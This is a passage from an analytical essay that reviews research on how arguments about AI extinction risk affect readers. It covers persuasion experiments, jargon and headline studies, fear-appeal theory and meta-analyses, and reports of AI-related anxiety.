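No self-described expert raised their estimate, but the fall in that group comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the objections. Most of the pattern could also arise because people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to raise their estimate when they hear it again. Even perfectly rational listeners would therefore change their estimates less if they knew the subject. This fits Field's survey, in which AI experts hardly changed their views after reading a warning. The audience also rated their own familiarity with the subject only after the event, and an hour with Soares could have changed what they considered "a little" familiarity.

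Soares gave the talk, Kestin ran the discussion, and the two of them wrote the study. Both had reason to hope that the event would have an effect, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. There was no control group, such as an audience at a talk on another subject. About 180 people came, so the 89 are only half, and 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. We can't tell whether those 40 were bored, unconvinced or in a hurry.

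Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to report one, even in an anonymous poll. They are somewhat reassured that people became surer of their answers on average, and that those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, as we would expect if they had really learned something. But an hour with a fluent speaker could also raise both the estimates and the confidence of people who had learned very little.

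### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's pilot has a far more impressive headline figure than any of these studies. After about three minutes of reading and answering questions, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson concludes that influencing how people feel about the danger is highly tractable.

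The wording of the question contributed a lot to the reported increase in concern. Participants chose from five answers about how the reading had affected their concern: one for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for different degrees of "more concerned". Someone who picked an answer at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. In addition, 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, some of whom had heard about AI risk from Wilson for months.

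Even with balanced answers, self-reported change would be weak evidence, because participants have to remember what they thought before reading the text and judge how much of any difference it caused. Wilson took no measurement beforehand that could correct their memories. "More concerned" can also mean "I agree with this text" or "this is a serious subject", and it is an easy answer for people who want to be polite, since they don't have to give a number that might look silly. When AI Impacts asked for a number before and after, only 20% gave a higher one afterwards. The texts were different, so the questions can't account for the whole gap between 20% and 79%, but I expect they account for much of it.

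In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, an advocate who built a chatbot to persuade people of the risk describes a similar problem. The advocate asked users to rate how far the chatbot had changed their minds. Some gave it zero because they already agreed, while some AI safety researchers gave it positive ratings, though they presumably hadn't needed persuading. Ratings were also optional.

A control group solves part of this if its members can't easily tell they are in it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of chatbots and political hostility, warns that demand effects are a bigger worry when one group has a conversation and the other only fills in a survey, because the difference reveals what the researchers are testing. AI Impacts' music argument was a good idea because everyone read something and had been told it was an argument about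 a threat to humanity.

### Fear and concern

None of the studies so far measured fear. AI Impacts, Georgiadis, and Kestin and Soares asked mainly about probability, and Hou and colleagues asked about opinions.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports a recent experiment that comes closer. Soon after the launch of Moltbook, an early social network where AI agents talk to one another without people, researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a brief article about either such networks or helpful uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and reported more anxiety about AI in general than the other group. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect.

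The article described something that already existed, and it still raised readers' sense of existential threat. Perhaps participants could picture machines conspiring on a website more easily than follow an abstract argument, which would fit the explanation that feelings depend on what people can imagine. But the comparison article may have reassured its readers, which would explain part of the difference. The finding about heavy users is also fragile because the study had just 170 participants.

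Studies more often measure concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who rated their concern before and after reading one story. Every story raised concern, and stories about an individual victim raised it more than those built on statistics. Most of the stories were about harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. The most compelling one was a hypothetical story about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, a harm far short of human extinction.

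### A month later

The only direct evidence on whether reading about AI risk has a lasting effect is ten years old. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, argued that we may not live in a computer simulation. Participants then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

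The four AI essays raised concern by about half a point, and their readers ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. All four had about the same effect, and roughly two-thirds of it remained a month later.

To reduce anchoring and demand effects, Alexander had only about half the participants rate their concern before reading, so the rest had no earlier number to stick to or to raise out of politeness. Both halves gave similar results. But a commenter pointed out that people who had read a warning about AI on the blog of a writer they liked could still report more concern than they felt, whether or not they had given a number first. Alexander replied that some participants hadn't noticed that the placebo was a placebo.

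These readers were also unusually familiar with the debate over AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it fairly well. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 came back for the second. If those who had lost interest in AI were less likely to return, the true effect faded more than the measured one.

Research on other political subjects has found faster fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Nobody measured the Harvard audience's views again, but if their 6.4-point rise faded at a rate between those found in these two studies, about 2 to 4 points would have remained by mid-April.

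### How large the effect is

The studies used different questions and different people, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What people read or heard | Comparison | Average change | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | A short argument | An argument about music | p(doom) up 1.3 points | None |
| Georgiadis | A news article or video | None | Chance of extinction up 6.8 points | None |
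| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | None | p(doom) up 6.4 points | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Several pages of warnings | Neutral articles | View of AI's impact down 0.40 on a five-point scale | None |
| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | An essay on another subject | Concern up 0.5 on a ten-point scale | About two-thirds left after a month |

One-sided material makes people somewhat more worried on average. This result is fairly consistent across experiments, with or without a proper comparison group. The exception is AI Impacts' first poll, in which participants also read the other side.

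The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because the two biggest rises in p(doom) in the table come from studies with no comparison group. The AI Impacts study had one, and its rise was tiny. A person who goes from 24% to 25.3% is treating the argument as only about 7% more likely to sound convincing if the danger is real than if it isn't, which is almost no evidence. But averages can hide a few large changes. In the Harvard study, people who changed their answer moved by at least one whole range, and most of those who had heard only a little about the subject changed theirs.

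Fewer people may now be new to the argument. Almost all of this research took place before September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached people far outside the AI companies, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. If newcomers change their minds most because the argument is new to them, the same talk or article might now change fewer minds, even though more people are already worried.

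Most of these experiments also relied on forced exposure, meaning that researchers paid people to read something they might otherwise have skipped. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 and excluded the answers of anyone who failed the reading test, so they measured changes only in people who got to the end.

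## Does the way these arguments are written drive readers away?

Most people who see the title of an article about AI extinction will never open it, and some who open it will stop halfway. Advocates and critics both suspect that the writing drives away some readers who would otherwise have stayed. An alarming title, length, jargon, a desperate tone, or signs that the author belongs to an odd subculture could each make people leave before they reach the reasoning.

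The way these arguments are written drives readers away only if some of the people who left would have stayed for a different version of the same argument. That excludes people who skip every article about AI and people who read all six steps of the argument and reject one. Because readers choose whether to open, finish or share a text, those who remain differ from those who leave. Comments and thank-you letters come from those who remain, so a writer may never learn why the others left.

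### Ten thousand people see a title

Suppose a writer publishes two versions of the same argument, and 10,000 people see the title of each. With some invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| See the title | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Open the article | 500 (5%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Finish it | 300 (60% of those who open it) | 750 (50% of those who open it) |
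| Average rise in finishers' p(doom) | 10 points | 4 points |
| Total change | 3,000 points | 3,000 points |

The total is the same, but version A looks far more persuasive to its author because a larger share of its readers finish it, and those who finish change their estimates two and a half times as much. If the author mainly wants people to understand the argument, whatever they conclude, version B is clearly better, because 750 people finish it instead of 300.

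Some of the 10 points may be due to the readers rather than the text. People who open a frightening article may be easier to persuade than people who scroll past it, so version A might have moved version B's readers by only 3 points. The total also leaves out any effect on people who saw only the title. If version A's title made the author look like a crank, and the 9,500 people who didn't open it lowered their p(doom) by an average of 0.1 points, their drop would cancel 950 of the 3,000 points.

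Paying people to read a randomly assigned text can show how it affects those who read it, but not whether the writing drives readers away, because participants don't choose what to read. Yudkowsky's article in Time raised estimates of extinction risk more than any other item in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies. It may have been the best item, or it may have been one that most people would have scrolled past outside a study.

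Some people quit even in these experiments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 24 of the experts never got past the assigned reading, which was supposed to take less than five minutes, though some of them may have quit before they reached it. Field randomly assigned one of four texts to each expert, so comparing the number of dropouts for each text would have been a small test of whether the writing drives readers away. However, the paper gives only the total, and an even split would have meant just six dropouts per text.

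### Jargon and belonging

The best-known evidence that wording can make people feel unwelcome comes from research on other technologies. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) describes an experiment led by communication researcher Hillary Shulman, in which 650 adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. One version of the robot paragraph used the phrase "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the other explained that programming made the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

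*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment in which people who read jargon were less interested in science afterwards, felt less informed about it and were less likely to think they were good at it. Half of them could see a plain definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this didn't make the text feel any easier. The paper also reports that jargon affected how much readers identified with the science community, which in turn affected their interest. Shulman thinks specialised words make readers feel they don't belong, and that a definition comes too late to change this.

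Writing about AI extinction contains plenty of jargon, including "instrumental convergence", which most of Field's experts had at most heard of. But the experiment used an extreme amount of it. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), which analysed the same participants' attitudes to the technologies, reports that each three-sentence paragraph contained ten technical terms. Even so, average ratings of how easy the text was to read fell only from 5.27 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale. The participants were also paid, and each paragraph stayed on the screen for at least four seconds. So the experiment shows that jargon makes people feel a subject isn't for them, but not that it makes them stop reading.

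How much jargon matters seems to depend on how much people already care about the topic. In the first weeks of the American COVID-19 lockdowns, Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don’t dumb it down*, gave 393 people a text about the virus, flood risk or federal emergency policy. Jargon made the flood and policy texts harder to read but had no significant effect on the COVID-19 text, presumably because people badly wanted to know what it said. (The difference between the flood and COVID-19 results was not quite statistically significant.) If the same is true of AI, people who are already worried will hardly notice the jargon that puts off everyone else, and a worried writer who tests a draft on worried friends will get misleading feedback.

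Jargon can also make a message more credible, which people who advise against it usually overlook. In the same experiment, people who found a text harder trusted it less. But among people who found the texts equally easy, those who had read jargon rated the message about a third of a point more credible on a seven-point scale. With both effects combined, jargon seems to have made even the flood and policy texts slightly more credible.

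In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers had invented the terms, because people assumed that the terms filled the gap in the explanation. Adding jargon to a complete explanation didn't make it more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Both changes made the explanation harder to understand. Circular explanations with jargon became less appealing when participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves.

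Technical language could therefore help a writer who skips one of the six steps in the extinction argument, but hurt a writer who explains them all. It could also attract some readers for a bad reason, and a writer who only counted readers wouldn't notice.

### What makes people open an article

News sites test headlines by showing different visitors different headlines for the same story and counting the clicks. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed about 30,000 of these experiments from The Washington Post and Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories and clickbait. Simpler headlines, with more common words and a less formal style, got more clicks. The effect was tiny, with differences in simplicity accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in clicks at the Post and even less at Upworthy.

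The effect was much larger when the researchers wrote simple and complex versions of the same headlines themselves and mixed them with others. Among the people who made a choice, 69% picked one of these headlines when they were simple and 44% when they were complex. People also recognised phrases from the simple ones better a few minutes later. Professional writers, including journalists, did the same task and did not prefer the simple headlines. This supports the part of the hypothesis about writers, since people who write for a living may not notice what puts their readers off.

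One reply to complaints about alarming titles is that they attract readers, and the same kind of evidence supports it. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) found in *Negativity drives online news consumption* that each negative word in an Upworthy headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1%. Negative articles also spread further, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. By these standards, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good title, because all its words are common and "dies" is strongly negative.

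But the 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so for every 10,000 people who saw a headline, an extra negative word would bring in about three more readers, on top of 139. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than a claim that the reader is going to die. Click rates differed far more between whole headlines. Two headlines for the same story, for example, had click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%. A threefold gap like the one between versions A and B is therefore possible, but the click data don't show whether an extinction title would get more clicks or fewer.

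People tend to pick material that fits what they already think or care about, a tendency researchers call selective exposure. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites a finding that people interested in politics were more likely to choose negative and cynical news. A title about everyone dying might similarly attract people who already follow the debate over AI, just as Soares's talk at Harvard drew an audience that was already worried. The title would then seem successful without reaching anyone new.

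The appeal of a title about AI killing everyone could also wear off. Upworthy's later stories got fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues attribute the decline to the style losing its novelty. After the warnings of September 2026, a title about AI killing everyone is no longer very novel either.

### Which texts AI researchers preferred

Complaints about tone are hard to separate from disagreement with the message, as a test with machine-learning researchers shows. In 2022 Vael Gates, who had interviewed many AI researchers about risk, worked with a colleague on a pilot called *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* About 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences went through the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

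The AI researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher. They least liked a talk by Carlsmith on his case for existential risk, although people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, thought highly of it. The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

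Length can't explain this ranking. Carlsmith's talk took 37 minutes, while a 48-minute talk by Gates came second (though the researchers may have known who was asking). The favourites also tended to be more technical, which we wouldn't expect if jargon put everybody off. Perhaps machine-learning researchers take technical terms as a sign that the material is meant for them, while members of the public feel excluded by them.

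However, a commenter pointed out that some of the popular pieces put less emphasis on the risk of extinction, while two of the least popular were the most direct about it. The researchers may have disliked the conclusion, in which case better prose wouldn't have helped. The pilot also didn't measure whether any of the pieces had changed their minds, or which ones they would have opened without being asked. And their complaints about speculation date from 2022, when AI systems could do far less.

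Field's survey included one of the same texts, an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which the experts found the most convincing of the four. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, and changing the tone would not answer that objection.

### Readers who say they were put off

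First-hand accounts are the most direct evidence that the writing bothers people. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum finds titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" extremely tough emotionally and visits the forum less because of them. The user wants writers to avoid causing needless distress, but not to water down a realistic appraisal. Someone replied that honesty should win when it conflicts with a pleasant atmosphere.

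This user had known the reasoning for a long time, so the title drove away someone already convinced that the subject mattered. That is a real loss, but the hypothesis is about a different one.

A professional forecaster of financial prices has a perspective closer to the general reader's. In 2023 he tried to explain on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate over AI extinction took shape, why intelligent outsiders don't find its material persuasive. He complained that it was full of unnecessary jargon, that the pages explaining basic concepts were far too long, and that one of Yudkowsky's best-known essays read like a rant. He also thought that claiming a 50% or 60% risk would be more believable than claiming one over 90%.

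The forecaster also objected to the argument itself. He doubted that intelligence alone would let an AI invent new technologies quickly, and he thought nobody could be 90% sure about something so complicated. If Yudkowsky really is that sure, stating a lower number would be dishonest, so the second objection is to what he believes, not how he writes. The writing didn't drive the forecaster away, either. He read a great deal of it and ended up taking the risk seriously.

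Someone who makes videos about AI safety replied to him that a true claim may have no explanation that is both short and convincing. A short text leaves out answers to reasonable objections, and some people decide a long one isn't worth their time. If so, some readers would leave however the argument was written, because the subject is difficult.

Tone bothers some people who accept much of the reasoning. *Consider chilling out in 2028* says the warnings have "some sound logic" and a real concern behind them, but that their desperate tone sounds like it comes from people who are "excited and transfixed by the horror". Others react to the community more than to any text. In *Here are my rules of thumb for improving communication*, an Effective Altruism Forum user describes growing repugnance, horror and anger towards LessWrong's culture.

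Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object to the form of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as well as its content. They wanted evidence and clear premises, and say that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story. In the chapter with the book's main argument about AI systems' goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company. They compare the book's approach to theology because both use long chains of reasoning about all-powerful beings and end in either salvation or doom. They still read the book closely, though, and Sigal Samuel found it compelling. The parables may have kept other readers reading.

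Nearly all these accounts come from people who stayed long enough to write about what they disliked. Readers who were driven away early would rarely write about it, so we mostly hear about them second-hand. One LessWrong commenter describes a brother who decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist and the community as something like a cult. The same commenter knew of a culturally influential person who was interested but looked no further after a researcher at Google linked the community to the alt-right.

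These two people fit the hypothesis in that they left without engaging with the argument, but they left because of the reputation of the people making it. Making the article clearer wouldn't have been enough to reach them, though they might have engaged with it if somebody they trusted had written it.

A conservative psychology professor thinks that too many atheists in AI safety are hostile or dismissive towards religion, and that this makes them poor messengers to believers. In a 2025 talk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, he called superintelligence a false god and attacked AI developers as liberal atheists from the Bay Area. He says the audience asked good questions, but he didn't measure anyone's beliefs before or after the talk.

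When he posted the speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was glad he had given it but thought it would be manipulative for him to play on a fear of atheism he didn't share. The phrases meant to show the intended audience that the speech was for them made this reader uneasy.

Bleak writing also wins some people over. One reader of a very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky said it had finally convinced them to work on the problem, because they could no longer assume that the experts would save the world. Someone replied that the same post would demoralise others. Both are probably right, and we can't tell from a handful of comments which reaction is more common.

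### Avoiding the subject itself

Some people may skip articles about AI extinction because they understand the title and don't want to know more. This would be information avoidance, the choice not to learn something that is freely available, as when somebody puts off a medical test because they dread the result. If this is why people skip these articles, plainer language could drive more of them away, because a clearer title would show more people that the subject is one they don't want to know about.

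Somebody suggested labelling pessimistic posts so that people who felt overwhelmed could hide them. The Effective Altruism Forum user who disliked "We're All Gonna Die" turned the idea down, partly for fear of missing something important. Most readers can just scroll past such posts without ever having to state a preference.

Readers may leave because the writing is bad or because they avoid the subject of extinction. If the writing is at fault, a better version should keep more readers even when its title is equally clear about extinction. If readers are avoiding the subject, only a title that hides it would help, and many would leave as soon as they found out what the piece was about. The headline experiments measured only clicks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

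### The part that nobody has tested

No experiment described here shows that rewriting an argument about AI extinction would keep people reading who now stop, or that they would change their minds if they kept reading.

To test this properly, researchers would show each person one of two titles among ordinary headlines, leave them free to ignore it, and record who opened the article and who finished it. A few days later, the researchers would ask everyone, including those who scrolled past, to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction and to summarize the argument.

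Researchers would need only about 150 people per version to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 5% and 15% opening the article. Measuring changes in belief would take many more people. In the invented example, each version raised p(doom) by an average of only 0.3 points across all 10,000 people who saw the title. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need nearly 18,000 people who saw the title, and as many who didn't, to have the same chance of detecting that rise. Paying a few hundred people to read to the end is far easier.

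## Does frightening readers help or backfire?

After finishing a frightening article, a reader might sign a petition or close the page and try to forget it. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) tried to explain why people react so differently to fear appeals, which are messages meant to scare people into acting. Witte's theory, the extended parallel process model, comes from research on health campaigns but is easy to apply to an essay about extinction.

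### Judging the threat, then the remedy

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains the model with the example of skin cancer. People first judge how serious the disease is and how likely they are to get it. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it worries them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether sunscreen works and whether they can use it properly. Someone who believes both buys sunscreen, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help can only control the fear, by refusing to think about cancer, playing down the danger or deciding that the message is manipulative.

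| What the person concludes | What the model predicts | A reader of an extinction essay |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is small or irrelevant | Ignores the message | Decides that such powerful AI is a century away and goes back to work |
| The threat is serious and something can be done | Acts on the danger | Writes to a member of parliament about a treaty |
| The threat is serious and nothing can be done | Manages the fear | Makes a joke, calls the writer a fearmonger or avoids the subject |

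If a message doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on what they already believe about their chances. Few readers have any experience of reducing the risk from AI, so an essay that ends with humanity dying out will leave most of them in the bottom row.

The model also predicts that a writer can lose a willing reader by going on too long about the danger. This happens at what Witte calls the critical point, when the threat starts to outweigh efficacy. Suppose an essay has convinced someone that AI is dangerous and that a treaty would help. Ten more pages on how a superintelligence would defeat any human plan might then persuade them that the treaty is hopeless too. The fifth step of the extinction argument, that the systems will win, both raises the threat and lowers efficacy, unless the writer makes clear that stopping anyone from building such a system is a different task from fighting it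 afterwards.

Playing the threat down also has a drawback. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated how serious radon was and assumed their own homes had less of it than average.

The critical point is hard to test because threat and efficacy have no common unit. Whether or not a reader acts, we can explain the result afterwards by saying that one was higher than the other. It is also harder to distinguish managing fear from managing danger with AI than with skin cancer. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear, but a protest may be one of the few things an ordinary person can do about a reactor, or about AI.

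A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how such a theory can mislead. The writer argues that AI will cause human extinction and that nothing can stop it, and reports that readers mostly joked, avoided the subject or just confirmed they had read the essay. Witte's model predicts much the same response to a threat without a remedy. But A. Nobody also treats the reply that there must be some way to control AI as a psychological defence. That reply is an objection to the claim that nothing can stop extinction, and a calm reader could make it.

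### What fear appeals do on average

The claim that fear backfires goes back at least to 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes early research by Janis and Feshbach, who found that people respond to alarming topics by not paying attention, becoming hostile to the communicator or avoiding the message. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* makes a weaker claim, that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

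Frightening messages help, on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who got a more frightening message with people who got a milder one or none. The more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who got the more frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58% of the time.

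Frightening messages that included an efficacy statement, such as a reassurance that condoms work and are easy to use, had an average effect of 0.43. Those without one still had an effect of 0.21. So including such a statement seems to make a frightening message about twice as effective, but leaving it out doesn't usually make the message backfire.

The two sets of messages may have differed in other ways, so experiments that varied efficacy directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, the more frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the more frightening message worked about equally well with an efficacy message (0.52) and without one (0.59).

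Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. They mean that none of the categories they examined had a clearly negative average. Some studies had negative results, such as an effect of −1.57 on the behaviour of 52 smokers in 1966, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. Some fear appeals probably backfire, but nobody has worked out which ones.

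In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderate and high levels of fear, the extra fear made almost no difference (−0.05), though the estimate is imprecise enough that a modest gain or loss is possible.

The other result is that messages using the word "death" had a smaller average effect (0.16) than messages that didn't (0.34) when researchers measured effects on the same day. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because the confidence intervals overlap. But the overlap is small, and I calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. It may still be a fluke, because the researchers made many comparisons, and the gap was smaller and much less certain in studies that waited more than two weeks to measure effects.

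The meta-analysis didn't settle the argument. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Kok and colleagues later argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The critics' case is strongest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

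In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions but didn't reliably change behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour. An essay resembles the first kind of message if it describes the end of humanity at length but barely explains why it is likely.

### A frightening text in 63 countries

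*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports an experiment in which stirring up negative emotion increased sharing the most. It measured how one frightening text affected several outcomes. Participants read that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

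Afterwards, everyone could plant up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the frightening text completed fewer pages than the control group.

People who read the frightening text may have planted fewer trees because a few trees seemed futile against such a huge problem, as Witte's model would suggest. They may also have been tired of the survey, as the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the others seemed to increase planting, but the frightening text did not.

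Sharing was much easier, since participants only had to say whether they would post a tip that skipping meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The tip offered a remedy anyone could try, so efficacy may have been higher than in the tree task. This also fits the meta-analysis, in which fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended doing something once and 0.21 when they recommended doing it repeatedly.

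The text also reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. Yet it made even people who generally didn't believe in climate change more willing to share the tip. A writer who judged an extinction essay by how often people shared it could therefore think it had succeeded when it was turning doubtful readers against regulation.

### A danger with no track record

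Health campaigns warn about things that have already killed people, and the advice usually helps the person who follows it. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, and no reader can protect their family from one by changing their own habits. We should expect more readers to dismiss the danger, as they did with radon, and more of those who take it seriously to feel helpless.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about dangers that threaten everyone at once. Its 13 samples on the environment and society had an average effect of 0.24, close to the overall figure. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a threat to the listener's family had a strong effect (0.84) and a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), but each comparison included fewer than 30 people. Participants in the meta-analysis were also young, about 23 on average.

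Like most studies of AI arguments, these experiments also gave people a message they might otherwise have avoided, so the experiments could have missed readers who would normally be scared away.

Efficacy is the hardest part to apply to AI extinction. Suppose a million letters to politicians would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The average letter would then reduce it by one in a billion, which nobody would notice, but with eight billion lives at stake, it would save eight in expectation. A person can therefore feel powerless while doing something worthwhile, though nobody knows whether letters would have even this much effect.

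Some remedies also fail even though they are easy to understand. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their own carbon footprint, a popular technique, didn't motivate them to change their behaviour. A writer can't fix this by overstating what readers can do. A writer who thinks a treaty has a 10% chance of working can't honestly imply better odds.

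People may want to hear about plans more than about the danger. In a poll that Witte cites, taken after the Chernobyl disaster, 11% of people living near two French nuclear power stations wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

### Picturing friends dying

Some advocates frighten themselves on purpose. The advocate who thinks people should freeze when they truly absorb the argument recommends a visualisation exercise. You picture your home in detail, then imagine your best friends arriving for drinks and greet each of them by name. Next, a chemical trigger activates a virus that everyone already carries, an idea taken from Yudkowsky. You watch your friends collapse one by one and hear their last words.

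The advocate says this helps with motivation, because gut feelings don't automatically change when someone changes their mind. It is also painful. The advocate does it only half-heartedly and tells readers to skip it if they aren't ready.

Nobody seems to have tested this exercise, but a gentler kind of guided imagining makes distant risks feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellites, in which an AI tool supplied a scenario's outline and physical details while participants added their own perspective and emotions. The risks felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to them than to people who read an expert's scenario. But feeling closer to a danger doesn't always lead to action. In the climate experiment, making climate change feel closer raised belief but reduced tree planting.

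The exercise makes the threat more vivid but doesn't strengthen people's belief that they can do something effective about it. That may suit the advocate, who can go back to persuading people afterwards, but someone with no idea what to do would be left with only the images.

### Distress

In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, published in the autumn of 2026 after Coxon's resignation, two therapists say that more of their clients are anxious about AI. They consider some concern reasonable, but warn that catastrophic thoughts can make people lose touch with their values and stop being present with friends and family. Asharq Al-Awsat's *"AI depression" is reaching therapists' clinics*, published that October, describes a workshop in Oregon where about half the therapists said that clients had raised existential worries about AI.

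The same article describes a mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She compares the worry to a thorn in her shoe that pricks her whatever she is doing. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control.

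In Witte's terms, the therapist helped her control the fear rather than the danger. In the model, that counts as a failure, because health campaigns are meant to change people's behaviour. But controlling the fear is probably right for someone who can't stop thinking about a danger and has little power over it. The same advice might help the nurse who lies awake over a 2% chance of extinction, and she could take it without believing that the chance was any lower.

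We can't tell from these accounts how common such distress is, since people in therapy are more likely than others to be anxious already. Larger surveys tend not to measure it. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a January 2025 survey of 3,270 German adults, who scored an average of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, but the scale measures anxiety about AI's effects on people's own lives. No study described here has counted how many readers of an extinction essay are still distressed a week later.

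The effect of frightening readers probably depends a lot on who they are. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, links fears about human survival to a low tolerance of uncertainty and a habit of interpreting uncertain events as catastrophes. According to the review, imagined scenarios and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen these fears. Writers can't know which readers have these tendencies, so they have good reason to warn people before a scene like the one with the virus.

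### Anger and hope

Fear appeals may work by provoking emotions other than fear. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis measured fear, and Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the messages may also have made people angry, disgusted or ashamed.

Writers who want political action have a reason to provoke anger, because it gives readers someone to hold responsible. Coxon's accusation that AI developers are "gambling with our lives" invites anger at least as much as fear. But readers may turn that anger on the writer, as Janis and Feshbach observed. People who are angry at a company may also support whatever hurts it, whether or not that makes AI safer.

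There is better evidence for using hopeful messages. Another group in the climate experiment read about successful collective action, including the restoration of the ozone layer and protests that pushed five American governors to build a charging network for electric vehicles. The text said there was still time to make a difference if people demanded change together. Reading it increased belief in climate change, even among sceptics, and increased support for climate policies among people with at least a modest level of belief.

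An essay about AI could use the same approach, but it would have to be honest about how its examples differ from AI. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but it isn't clear what could replace superintelligent AI. The essay would also have to describe a real danger, because hope alone gives the reader no reason to act.

In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle compares anxiety about AI to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong but that action would be futile.

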